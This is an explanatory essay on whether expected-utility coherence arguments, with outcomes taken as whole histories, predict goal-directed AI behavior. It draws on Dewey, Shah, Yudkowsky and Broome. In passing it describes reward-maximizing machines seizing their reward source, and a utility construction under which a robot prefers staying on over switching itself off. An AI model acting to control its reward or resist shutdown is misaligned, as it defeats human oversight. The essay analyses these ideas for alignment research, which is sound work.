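# Expected-utility coherence over whole histories: why it rules out almost no behavior

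## Preferences, outcomes and coherence arguments

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results are uncertain. The rule is to score each option's possible results by how good they are, multiply each score by the result's probability, add up the products, and choose the option with the highest total. Blaise Pascal used an early form of this rule in the seventeenth century to divide the stakes of an interrupted game, with money as the score. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions chooses as if by this rule, whatever they want.

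Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, predict from this and similar results that a sufficiently capable machine will look like an expected-utility maximizer. People disagree about how much we can infer from this about the machine's behavior. Much of the disagreement is about what kind of thing the machine's preferences are about, which the mathematics doesn't specify.

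### A walk with or without an umbrella

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 60%. The walk has three possible outcomes: the walker gets wet, stays dry but has to carry an umbrella, or stays dry with free hands. An outcome is whatever the agent's preferences rank, and a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with a 60% chance of "wet" and a 40% chance of "dry and free". Taking it is also a lottery, with a 100% chance of "dry but encumbered".

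A preference is a comparison between two such options. Many economists identify preferences with choices, so the walker prefers whatever the walker picks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers instead treat a preference as a judgment that explains the choice. On that view, people can fail to act on their preferences.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. Suppose "wet" gets 0, "dry but encumbered" 5 and "dry and free" 10. Then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the numbers are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. The numbers therefore represent the walker's attitude to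 risk among these outcomes as well as their ranking. With the first set, the walker would be indifferent between carrying the umbrella for certain and an even chance of getting wet or walking free. With the second set, the walker would be indifferent if the chance of walking free were one in three. The forecast offers a 40% chance, which lies between these two thresholds, so the best choice depends on which set describes the walker.

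That covers a single choice. Describing an agent that acts repeatedly, such as a walker who goes out every day for a month, takes a few more terms. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history so far, such as "take the umbrella if it rained yesterday, otherwise leave it." A world state is a snapshot of the world at one moment, such as six in the evening with the walker at home and dry and the umbrella in its stand. A history is the full sequence of states or observations, and of the agent's actions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls the full sequence a trajectory and keeps "history" for the part the agent has seen so far, but much of the debate over coherence uses the two words interchangeably.

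Many histories can lead to the same world state. One walker carries an umbrella through five hours of sunshine and another leaves it in the stand, but at six o'clock both are home and dry, with the umbrella in the stand. An agent that cared only about the state at six o'clock would be indifferent between the two afternoons. The encyclopedia's walker is not indifferent, because "dry but encumbered" describes how the walk went rather than where it ended, so even this ordinary example involves a preference about the path.

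### Four axioms and a theorem

Unlike the example, which started with numbers, Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with an agent's preferences between lotteries and asked when some set of numbers would reproduce them. They found that the preferences must satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
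- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then there is some gamble between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of some third thing into both.

People have doubts about all four as demands of rationality. To take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is not obvious that a reasonable person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Continuity implies that a person would accept some small enough risk of death for ten dollars. That sounds wrong to many people, although they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

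The theorem is this. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M,

the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when Σ L(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ M(o)·u(o),

where L(o) is the probability that L gives to outcome o, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit: one can multiply every utility by the same positive number, or add the same constant to all of them, and nothing about the preferences changes. The mathematics is not in doubt, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) even supplies a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

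Whoever applies the theorem must choose the set of outcomes. The axioms restrict how preferences over that set fit together, and they apply in the same way whether its members are holiday destinations, world states or complete histories. Levine's statement of the theorem for mathematicians uses the set of trajectories as its example of a set of outcomes. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses an even more open definition in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), where a final outcome is a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. The theorem also leaves the ranking open, since expected utility maximization is, according to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), "compatible with any ranking of final outcomes" and so assumes nothing about the content of an agent's final goals.

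The theorem starts from an agent's preferences and uses a utility function to summarize them. Earlier accounts started from a quantity that existed before preferences were considered. For Pascal it was money, and in 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with the satisfaction that wealth brings, which he took to grow with the logarithm of a person's fortune. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes two readings of "maximize expected utility". One is "Given your utility function, maximize its expectation". The other is "Be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximize", and only this one is equivalent to satisfying the axioms. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms, and who chooses accordingly, is already maximizing expected utility and has no further quantity to aim at.

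The theorem cannot show that utility is psychologically real, something like strength of desire, though some philosophers hold that it is and may be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several of them object that being representable by a utility function is different from having one, since the same person may also fit a description on which they hold strange degrees of belief and do not maximize expected utility.

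### Paying a penny to go in a circle

One kind of argument for satisfying the axioms is that an agent that violates them will do worse by its own standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, explains the idea with a pizza example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

Suppose a diner prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. These preferences go in a circle, so no assignment of numbers to the three toppings can match them. The diner is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays the seller a penny to change it to pineapple. The seller then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both for free, and the diner accepts each time. The diner ends up with mushroom again but has lost a penny, so keeping the original slice would have been strictly better. Philosophers call this a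 money pump, because the seller could repeat the trades to take more money.

The example does not favor any particular topping. The three toppings can be strictly ordered in six ways, and a diner with any of these orderings would not pay to trade in a circle back to the original slice. Yudkowsky also notes that the penny stands for anything the diner would rather keep, such as the time it takes to move the slices.

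This pump can fail if the diner knows all three offers in advance, a problem Gustafsson discusses at length. The diner can see that taking the onion leads back to mushroom with a penny gone, and can stop at pineapple. But the seller can change the order of the offers. The seller first proposes that the diner pay a penny to keep the mushroom slice and end the trading. If the diner refuses, the seller will offer onion, and if the diner refuses that, pineapple. Reasoning backward, the diner sees that they would take pineapple over mushroom at the last offer, and would therefore take onion over pineapple at the one before. The choice at the start is therefore between onion and mushroom minus a penny. The diner prefers the latter, and so pays for a slice they could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses repairs like this one to defend money pumps that target violations of completeness,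 transitivity and independence. Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump for violations of continuity.

Independence is the axiom people most famously break. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky adapts an experiment that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais. Most people would rather have a million dollars for certain than a 90% chance of five million, but would rather have a 45% chance of five million than a 50% chance of one million. Yet the second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss, with nothing paid if the toss is lost. Someone with both preferences will pay a penny before the toss to switch from the million to the five-million gamble and, if they win the toss, another penny to switch back.

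### From avoidable losses to a prediction about machines

A coherence argument generalizes from such cases. An agent whose preferences violate the axioms will, in some situations, give up something it values for nothing, so an agent that never does this must choose as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. The agent need not have such a function in mind. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who wants only to save as many lives as possible. Leaving aside options too large for the budget, the administrator has to behave as though a life had a single price, perhaps buying everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and nothing that costs more. Otherwise, moving some money around would save more people. The administrator may never have thought of a price and may find the idea repugnant.

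Yudkowsky then extends this to AI, arguing that people will not be able to catch a powerful machine intelligence wasting its resources as the diner does, because any remaining waste will be too subtle for them to spot. To them, the machine will therefore look as if it had consistent preferences, and expected utility is the obvious framework for describing it. He does not claim to have proved this. A footnote calls the demonstrations "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", and he points to a theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald as the real argument for expected utility. He also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation.

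Even if violating the axioms leads to losses, powerful agents might still violate them. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent will correct itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, the likely loss is large enough to bother with, the prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent, and it can change its own preferences. Levine suggests that competition could also reduce incoherence, if agents that trade in circles end up poorer than their rivals. Whether training pushes AI systems toward coherence is a separate and largely empirical question.

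Even if the gap closes and powerful agents do come to look like expected-utility maximizers, we still need to say what they would be maximizing over. The pizza example works because everyone takes the outcomes to be slices of pizza plus the money in the diner's pocket. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and later pays to fly home. Like the diner, the traveler ends up back at the start with less money, but the airline has not exploited anyone, because the traveler wanted to spend some time in Paris and then come home. If an outcome can be a whole history like this trip, what can we infer about powerful agents' behavior from the prediction that they will look like expected-utility maximizers?

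## The proof that any behavior maximizes some utility function

If a utility function may score whole histories, then for every policy there is a utility function whose expectation that policy maximizes. This is true of a machine that cures diseases and of a machine that spins on the spot, so on one view, the prediction that powerful machines will look like expected-utility maximizers gives us no reason to expect one rather than the other. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of how AI safety researchers use expected utility theory, concludes that coherence alone is uninformative. Even an "agent" that does nothing maximizes some utility function, and researchers have to restrict the space of utility functions before they can derive anything stronger.

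People who hold this view accept von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but they start with the policy rather than the utility function. Levine models an agent in the usual order, starting with a utility function over trajectories and looking for the policy with the highest expected utility. But one can also start with a policy and construct a utility function that it maximizes. This works for any policy that specifies a definite act after each history.

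### A score for keeping to the policy

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, compared several designs for extremely intelligent machines. One kind receives a reward signal from outside and acts to get as much reward as possible. Dewey argued that such machines characteristically take control of whatever supplies the reward. Another kind, the observation-utility maximizer, instead applies a utility function to the whole sequence of its acts and observations. An early version of the paper explains that these machines have no characteristic behavior, because any agent can be described as one of them.

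The proof takes a few lines. Let π be the agent's policy, and let π(h) be the act it gives after history h. Define a utility function over complete histories:

U = 1 if every act in the history is the one π gives at that point, and U = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π always produces a history that scores 1, and no history scores more than 1, so π maximizes U. The proof assumes only that π specifies one act after each history, so it works equally well for wise and foolish policies. It even works for the diner who pays a penny to trade pizza slices in a circle. The history with the three trades and the missing penny scores 1, and the history in which the diner keeps the first slice scores 0.

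The utility function must depend on the agent's actions, because a function that scored only world states could not in general assign higher utility to a particular course of action.

### The same proof when the world is uncertain

Expected utility theory is about choice under uncertainty, and the construction still works when chance is involved. Suppose the walker decides whether to take the umbrella, sees whether it rains, which happens with probability p, and then decides whether to walk on or turn back. There are eight possible histories. One perverse policy is to leave the umbrella at home, walk on if it rains, and turn back if it stays dry. Dewey's function gives 1 to the two histories that this policy can produce and 0 to the other six. The possible policies then score as follows.

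| Policy | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the umbrella; walk on in rain, turn back if dry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave the umbrella; turn back either way | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |
| Leave the umbrella; walk on either way | 1 | 0 | p |
| Leave the umbrella; turn back in rain, walk on if dry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the umbrella, then do anything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

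The perverse policy scores 1 for every value of p, and it is the only policy that does so when rain and dry weather are both possible. If rain is certain, the policy of walking on in any weather also scores 1, because it differs from the perverse policy only in dry weather.

The same reasoning covers longer sequences of acts and observations. Any rival policy's expected utility is the probability that the agent finishes without reaching a point where the rival departs from π. That probability is at most 1, and less than 1 whenever the agent has some chance of reaching such a point.

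The walker in the ordinary umbrella example needs a forecast to choose well, but the perverse walker can ignore forecasts because the same policy is best at every p. When someone fits a utility function to a policy this way, the agent's beliefs about the world no longer help explain its choices.

### A score for each step

The best-known version of the argument, by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), scores each step separately. The function U(h, a) equals 1 if the policy would take act a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, and an agent that deviates from it collects less. Shah pointed to an earlier use of the idea in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which rewards a set of acceptable histories.

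Dewey's and Shah's functions differ in how they treat an agent that has departed from the policy. Under Dewey's function, a single wrong act fixes the score at 0, so the agent then has no reason to prefer one act over another. Under Shah's function, the agent loses one point but can still earn the rest by returning to the policy, so this function can also rationalize what the policy prescribes after a mistake.

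The chance to recover points causes a problem, however, when the agent can end the episode itself, as someone who co-wrote the reward-modeling paper pointed out in a comment under Shah's post. Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off at the first step and to sit still if it is ever left running, in an episode of at most ten steps. If the robot switches itself off, it earns 1 and the episode ends. If it stays on, it earns 0 for the first step and then 9 for sitting still through the other nine, so the utility function meant to rationalize switching off favors staying on.

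The co-author's repair is to give the agent 0 at every later step once it has deviated. The disobedient robot then earns nothing, and switching off is best again. Shah replied that he had been assuming that episodes never end, in which case either construction works. (With endless steps the total is infinite unless later steps count for less than earlier ones, so some discounting is necessary.)

Steep discounting is enough to repair the proof. A commenter used it in a related discussion, for a robot that twitches at every step. If the first step counts for 1, the second for 1/3, the third for 1/9, and so on, all the later steps together are worth at most half as much as the current one, so the agent never gains by skipping a step now to collect more later. In the off-switch case, the disobedient robot gives up 1 and gains less than 1/2. This version also keeps the advantage of Shah's original,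 because an agent that has deviated from the policy still does best by returning to it.

So the early-ending problem is a flaw in one formula, and the result still holds. But the problem shows that casual talk of "rewarding the agent for doing what it does" can mislead. If the reward for each act is fixed and the agent can affect how many rewards it gets, it may do better by changing what it does.

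### Twitching robots and the letter A

Shah wanted to show that even if very intelligent machines will look like expected-utility maximizers, it doesn't follow that they will be dangerous. He thinks that the danger comes from goal-directed behavior, and that coherence doesn't imply such behavior. He explicitly left the meaning of "goal-directed" to intuition. Grace takes him to mean roughly behavior that strikes people as goal-directed, such as acting similarly across situations and gathering resources.

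Shah gave three examples of agents that are not goal-directed in this sense. One is a robot that constantly twitches. Another always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A". The third follows a randomly generated policy that assigns an arbitrary act to every history. Each maximizes the utility function that the construction provides. Nobody has a particular way to exploit them either, and Shah finds it hard to say what exploiting them would mean, since the twitching robot and the random-policy agent don't seem to want anything.

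All behavior is consistent with maximizing the expected value of some utility function, and some behavior is not goal-directed. Therefore, we can't conclude that an agent is goal-directed from this consistency alone.

The twitching robot Shah had in mind is something like a random number generator connected to motors, which isn't trying to do anything. If it breaks down next Tuesday, the utility function we fit to it assigns maximum utility to breaking down next Tuesday. One commenter objected that such a robot could still be a threat, because it couldn't twitch if it broke down and so might want to gain control of resources to keep itself running. Shah agreed that a superintelligent machine trying to maximize its lifetime amount of twitching would be dangerous, but his robot has no such goal.

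"Twitch as much as possible" and "do exactly what this robot does" are therefore different utility functions. They may favor the same behavior for a long time, then favor different behavior when twitching less today would allow more twitching later. Only the first gives a reason to protect the robot. The post *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends the second kind of function to every object in the universe. Any object, even a rock, perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behavior and 0 to any others it might have had.

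Shah sees no contradiction in an intelligent version of these agents, in response to the possible objection that none of them is intelligent and the worry is about agents that are. An intelligent version could contain an accurate model of how the world will develop and how to change it, without that model influencing its actions. If we decide that such an agent doesn't count as intelligent, we have included goals in the definition of intelligence, so the conclusion that intelligent agents have goals follows from the definition.

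Shah fully agrees that nobody would build such a thing. But that is a claim about people and the processes that produce machines, and it needs its own evidence. He distinguished two arguments for expecting goal-directed AI, one from intelligence alone and one from what humans are likely to build, and his post disputes only the first. He does think people are likely to build goal-directed agents, as he wrote in later comments, but he doesn't think the theorems show it.

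The random policy also raises a practical difficulty. The proof shows that a utility function exists for every policy, but not that a physical machine could carry out every policy. To follow an arbitrary policy, an agent needs a table with an entry for every history. For the walker who goes out every day for a month, with two possible acts each morning and two possible kinds of weather afterward, the table needs about 380 quadrillion entries. The co-author who pointed out the early-ending problem also argued that tables for realistic agents would be larger than the physical universe, so the machines people actually build can't be anywhere near this extreme. Shah broadly accepted this but noted that a randomly twitching robot is easy to make.

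Shah's claim is compatible with a more careful argument for expected utility. *Why you must maximize expected utility* argues that an agent with a consistent direction in which it is trying to steer the future must be an expected-utility maximizer. Shah does not dispute this argument, which assumes from the start that the agent is steering. He thinks the usual conclusions follow if we assume that an agent cares about things, and that these are probably simple things. But he considers this to be assuming goal-directedness at the start.

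### The label that does no work

Several years before Shah's post, commenters on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, argued about what Dewey's proof shows. In 2011, one cited it to settle a dispute over whether people have utility functions, saying that any computable agent has one, including humans.

Another commenter replied that this was a "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the joke about a marksman who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The objection becomes clearer if we try to build the utility maximizer that Dewey describes. The machine has to score each available act and perform the one with the highest score. The scores depend on what the original agent would do, so the machine has to contain a copy of that agent or an equivalent program. It runs the copy, labels the resulting act "utility 1" and the others "utility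 0", and performs the act labeled 1. If we remove the labeling and the comparison, the machine still behaves the same way, because the labels play no part in choosing the act.

The first commenter answered that without those steps the machine wouldn't be a utility maximizer, and that the point of the construction was to exhibit one. That is a fair defense of the proof, but it does little to support the claim about people if that claim was supposed to tell us anything about how they choose or what they will do next. A utility function normally allows predictions because we can learn it in some situations and apply it in others. But to write down Dewey's function for a new situation, we must already know what the agent does there. In some cases we do know. We can write the function for the agent that always chooses "A" before it has acted, but then our prediction comes from the rule about the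 letter, and the utilities add nothing.

Refusing to count idle functions doesn't rescue the prediction about powerful machines, because the prediction was that machines will look to people as if they maximized expected utility. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator qualifies because of how the budget is spent, regardless of what the administrator is thinking. Someone who wants to exclude the twitching robot has to add a requirement, either on the mechanism that produces the behavior or on which utility functions count. Shah expects that a machine with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed. A function that someone has written out inside a machine must be fairly simple, and he thinks simple functions are particularly likely to lead to goal-directed behavior. But the coherence arguments don't show that a machine will contain such a function.

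### What the axioms still forbid

The slogan "all behavior maximizes some utility function" covers several results of different strength. The weakest assigns every history the same utility, which makes all policies equally good, so whatever the agent does maximizes utility. Grace mentions this as one way to interpret the twitching creature, which might be indifferent between all outcomes. Dewey's function gives a stronger result because it ranks the agent's policy above any policy that would act differently at a point the agent might reach.

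That stronger result fails for an agent that randomizes. Suppose the walker tosses a fair coin each morning to decide whether to take the umbrella. Under any utility function, the expected utility of tossing the coin is halfway between those of taking the umbrella and leaving it. If taking it scores 1 and leaving it scores 0, the coin-tosser gets 1/2 and would do better by always taking it. If both score 1, the coin-tosser gets 1, but so does a walker who never tosses a coin. An average can't exceed the largest number being averaged, so a randomizing policy can tie for best but can never be the only best policy.

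Many definitions of a policy allow such randomizing, including the one that Leike and colleagues use, in which the history determines a probability for each next act. Shah's third agent avoids the problem because the dice are rolled beforehand to make a table, where the agent looks up a definite act for each history. Dewey's function can therefore single out its policy. Whether a utility function can do the same for the twitching robot depends on where we draw the robot's boundary. If the numbers from the generator count as observations, then "twitch according to the number" is a definite rule, and some utility function makes it uniquely best. If the generator is part of how the robot chooses, its policy can at most tie for best.

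There are also preferences over histories that no utility function can match, even weakly. Take three histories, h1, h2 and h3. Suppose an agent prefers h2 for certain to a lottery with a 10/11 chance of h1 and a 1/11 chance of h3. A utility function u that represents this preference must satisfy

u(h2) > 10/11 · u(h1) + 1/11 · u(h3).

Multiply both sides by 0.11 and add 0.89 · u(h3) to each:

0.11 · u(h2) + 0.89 · u(h3) > 0.10 · u(h1) + 0.90 · u(h3).

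So the agent must also prefer an 11% chance of h2 to a 10% chance of h1, where it gets h3 if it loses either gamble. If it instead prefers the 10% chance of h1, it violates independence, and no utilities for the three histories, however strange, can fit its preferences. This is the pattern in Allais's gambles, with whole histories as the prizes. The axioms therefore rule out some preferences even when outcomes are whole histories.

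Shah explains that his construction works because an observer who knows the policy and exactly how the world responds can predict a single history with certainty. Most of the axioms concern lotteries, so they don't apply, and the only remaining requirement is a transitive ranking of histories. We can always provide one by ranking the history the agent chose above the others.

But the absence of chance can't be the whole explanation, because the construction also worked for the perverse walker, who faced real uncertainty about the weather. To observe a violation of independence, we would need to see the agent make two choices with the same three histories as prizes. A history includes what the agent was offered and what it did. If the agent accepts h2 for certain, then accepting it is part of h2. An agent that later wins the 11% gamble has a different history, in which it took a gamble and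 won, even if everything afterward is the same. The prizes in the second choice therefore can't be h1, h2 and h3 again, so the agent's behavior never reveals the pair of preferences that the axiom forbids.

A critic in the comments called the slogan that all behavior can be rationalized "wildly misleading", partly because it holds less well once we specify what a system would do in situations that don't arise. The critic thought we can often specify this in practice. Shah conceded that expected-utility maximization is not vacuous if we have the agent's full counterfactual behavior. He didn't think this changed his main conclusion, because the argument he was attacking assumes only that the machine is intelligent, and we can't derive its counterfactual choices from that. He agreed that we could learn a good deal about such choices for a particular AI system and then judge how coherent it is.

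The counterfactual behavior has to include more than a policy, which already gives an act after every possible history, including those that never occur. We would also need to know how the agent would choose between lotteries over complete histories, as if it stood outside all of them. We can't stage that choice, because staging it would add an event to the history. We could try to define the preference as what the agent would choose if it had plenty of time to think about two histories. Shah objects that one could say the same of a thermostat or a rock, unless we first explain what it means for an AI to "choose" between histories in a sense that excludes thermostats and rocks.

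We can get closer to a clean test of independence with software than with people. An experimenter can save a program's state, offer it the first pair of lotteries, restore the saved state, and offer it the second pair, so that the program has no memory of the first choice. But the program still sees different offers in the two runs, and a utility function over histories may score the runs differently for that reason alone. To say that the program violated independence, someone must first decide that getting h3 after refusing a sure thing is the same outcome as getting h3 after refusing another gamble, and the program's choices can't settle that question.

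## Philosophers on how finely outcomes may be described

Philosophers have argued since at least the early 1990s about when two outcomes count as the same, because they want to know when a person's preferences are irrational. Their examples involve holidays, fruit and stocks. "Reindividuation", or "redescription", means splitting one outcome into several by adding detail, such as which alternative the person refused. Much of the argument is about transitivity, which Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, calls the simplest and most plausible of the axioms. If redescription can make transitivity compatible with any preferences, it can probably do the same for the other axioms.

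### Maurice's holiday and the guest's apple

John Broome introduced the example of Maurice in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying home, because he thinks staying home would be cowardly. Choosing Rome over the mountains seems cultured to him rather than cowardly. His preferences go in a circle, like those of the diner who pays to trade pizza slices, but Maurice has an explanation that many people would accept.

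The circle disappears if "home" counts as two outcomes, since staying home after turning down Rome involves no cowardice and staying home after turning down the mountains does. Maurice can then rank four outcomes from best to worst: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice. All three of his choices follow from this ranking. He chooses home over Rome when the mountains aren't on offer, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying home out of cowardice.

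*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells Amartya Sen's 1993 example about good manners. A host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and keeps whichever one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when offered both apples. These choices form a cycle, which disappears if taking the big apple is split into two outcomes. Taking it is polite when it leaves the host an orange and greedy when it leaves the host a smaller apple. The guest then ranks the big apple taken politely first, followed by the orange, the small apple, and the big apple taken greedily.

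In both cases, something the person cares about matters in one pairing but not in the others. Filipović points out that such cases are easy to produce, because they require only two or more considerations that conflict in some pairs of options but not in all.

### If any redescription is allowed

Broome saw a danger in saving transitivity this way. If people may split outcomes however they like, they can make any preferences transitive, and the axiom no longer forbids anything. Broome called this the emptiness problem.

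Filipović illustrates it with Herb, who is choosing stocks and whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has peculiar feelings about the pairings. For example, he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. Herb can remove the circle as Maurice did, by splitting Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". He ranks the first at the top and the second at the bottom, with Renault and Volkswagen between them. Preferences that look plainly irrational can therefore be described as a consistent ranking.

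The same method works for any options. Transitivity connects two choices only if they have an outcome in common. If Herb prefers Fiat to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, transitivity requires him to prefer Fiat to Volkswagen, because the same Renault stock appears in both comparisons. If we label every option with the alternative it was offered against, no outcome appears in more than one pair, so pairwise choices can't form a cycle. Utility functions over whole histories rule out cycles in the same way, because a history includes what the agent was offered.

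The problem is worst for followers of David Hume, who held that someone could prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger without being unreasonable. Moderate Humeans, as Broome calls them, think that no preference is irrational on its own, leaving aside those that rest on false beliefs, but that a set of preferences can be irrational if they are inconsistent with each other. They therefore rely on axioms such as transitivity to identify irrational people. If redescribing outcomes can make every pattern of choices consistent, moderate Humeans can't criticize any of them, and their view becomes an extreme Humeanism that permits any preferences.

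### Broome's two remedies

Broome proposed two ways to keep transitivity from becoming empty. Under the first, a principle of individuation, two outcomes should count as distinct exactly when some difference between them could justify preferring one to the other. The second, a rational requirement of indifference, lets people divide outcomes as finely as they like but requires them to be indifferent between two outcomes when no difference between them could justify a preference.

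Suppose nothing about the pairing makes it rational for Herb to care which stock Fiat was compared with. Under the principle of individuation, there is only one Fiat outcome, and his preferences are circular. Under the requirement of indifference, there are two, but he has to value them equally. He can't do that and keep his preferences transitive, because he ranks one above Renault and Volkswagen and the other below them. He is therefore irrational under both conditions. Maurice is not irrational if staying home really would be cowardly, because cowardice makes the outcome worse. Broome calls a difference of this kind a justifier, and he regards the principle and the requirement as essentially the same condition.

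A Humean can't accept the requirement of indifference, because it rules out particular preferences even when they fit with everything else the person prefers. Applying the principle of individuation also requires already knowing which preferences are rational, though the principle may look more acceptable because it seems to concern only how we describe outcomes. A Humean who thinks that every preference is rational on its own would have to treat every difference between outcomes as a justifier, and transitivity would be empty again. Broome concludes that a Humean must either become extreme or stop being a Humean.

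His remedies give the intuitive verdicts on Maurice and Herb, but they require a theory of what makes outcomes better or worse, and Filipović doubts that anyone can supply one without arguing in a circle. In Filipović's variant of the story, Maurice would feel silly, rather than cowardly, if he stayed home and watched a documentary about mountains after refusing to see real ones. It is hard to say whether feeling silly makes staying home worse in the relevant sense without first deciding whether Maurice may rationally care about it, which the theory was supposed to determine. If silliness counts, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of certain pairings doesn't, since both are unpleasant feelings caused by a particular alternative. If silliness doesn't count, Maurice has to ignore something that matters to him, and it is unclear what he gains.

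Broome may still be right about the easy cases, but hard cases like this one show how much he has to add. Someone who accepts his remedies can no longer say that rationality is only a matter of consistency.

### Choices nobody could offer

In *Rational preference*, Dreier (1996) hoped to show that decision theory can serve as a theory of practical rationality, and he found the Humean view attractive. His reply to Broome uses preferences between options that nobody could offer together.

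On Maurice's new list, home without cowardice ranks above Rome, and Rome ranks above mountaineering. By transitivity, he must also prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is available, but he can ask himself which he would prefer if staying home were not cowardly. His preferences are transitive if he would prefer home, but if he would still prefer mountaineering, they are intransitive and cowardice doesn't explain his choices. Dreier calls preferences between options that can't be available together non-practical preferences. Because of them, transitivity still rules out some sets of preferences after redescription, without a list of things that people may care about. Someone who hadn't noticed the circle, or who noticed it but doesn't care how the options are paired, is still irrational.

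To pass this test, Herb has to prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen. Filipović thinks he plausibly does, because he dislikes Fiat only when the alternative is Volkswagen. Herb also has to prefer the Renault-paired Fiat to the Volkswagen-paired Fiat, which is also easy to suppose. So Herb passes, and so could anyone else with circular choices who has the matching imaginary preferences.

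A Humean could reply that Herb's story is inconsistent. If he wants only a higher return, and he knows that Fiat's return doesn't depend on which other stock a broker mentioned, then he has no reason by his own standards to value the two Fiats differently. If he still does, he may have a false belief about returns, which is an error Hume allowed for. Otherwise he cares about something besides returns, in which case he has odd tastes and a Humean should be willing to call him rational. This seems a fair answer to the charge that Dreier's test is too lenient with Herb. But a Humean who gives it concedes Broome's point about practical preferences, that no pattern of actual choices is ruled out. We can show that a person is irrational only by finding out what they would prefer in situations that can't arise.

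Mamou objects that the test identifies the wrong people. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because being in Italy when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. She seems to like skiing better than staying home, so nothing suggests that she would prefer "home when the alternative was Rome" to mountaineering, as Maurice must. She therefore fails the test, although her choices make as much sense as his. Mamou also imagines Alanis, who is like Mauricette except that she does prefer home to mountaineering when the alternative to home was Rome, because she enjoys the relief of having avoided homesickness. Alanis passes, but Mamou thinks she does so for the wrong reason, because the pairing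 of Rome with home drives her choices, while the test compares home with mountaineering.

Mauricette's case is less damaging than it looks, because we should split Rome rather than home. Her ranking, from best to worst, is then Rome without homesickness, mountaineering, home, and Rome with homesickness, which explains all three of her choices. It also implies that she would prefer Rome to home if she could go without feeling homesick, which is easy to believe. So she passes once we test the right split. As for Alanis, her relief at avoiding homesickness seems as good a reason to split home as Maurice's fear of being a coward. Mamou anticipates the reply that Dreier could test every such comparison, and says that this would be very demanding and still wouldn't explain which objects the person is choosing between. That objection still holds, because we had to know what Mauricette cares about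 to know which outcome to split, and we can't learn that from her three choices, which are the same as Maurice's.

### Everything the person cares about

Philip Pettit proposed in 1991 that people desire options because of the properties they expect those options to have. In Mamou's example, John wants to go to the movies tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, who wants to spend time with him. Going therefore has one property he likes and another he dislikes. If properties motivate people, we should distinguish outcomes by the properties that matter to the person choosing. Decision theory has no account of which properties those are, so Pettit concluded that it has to rely on folk psychology, our everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want.

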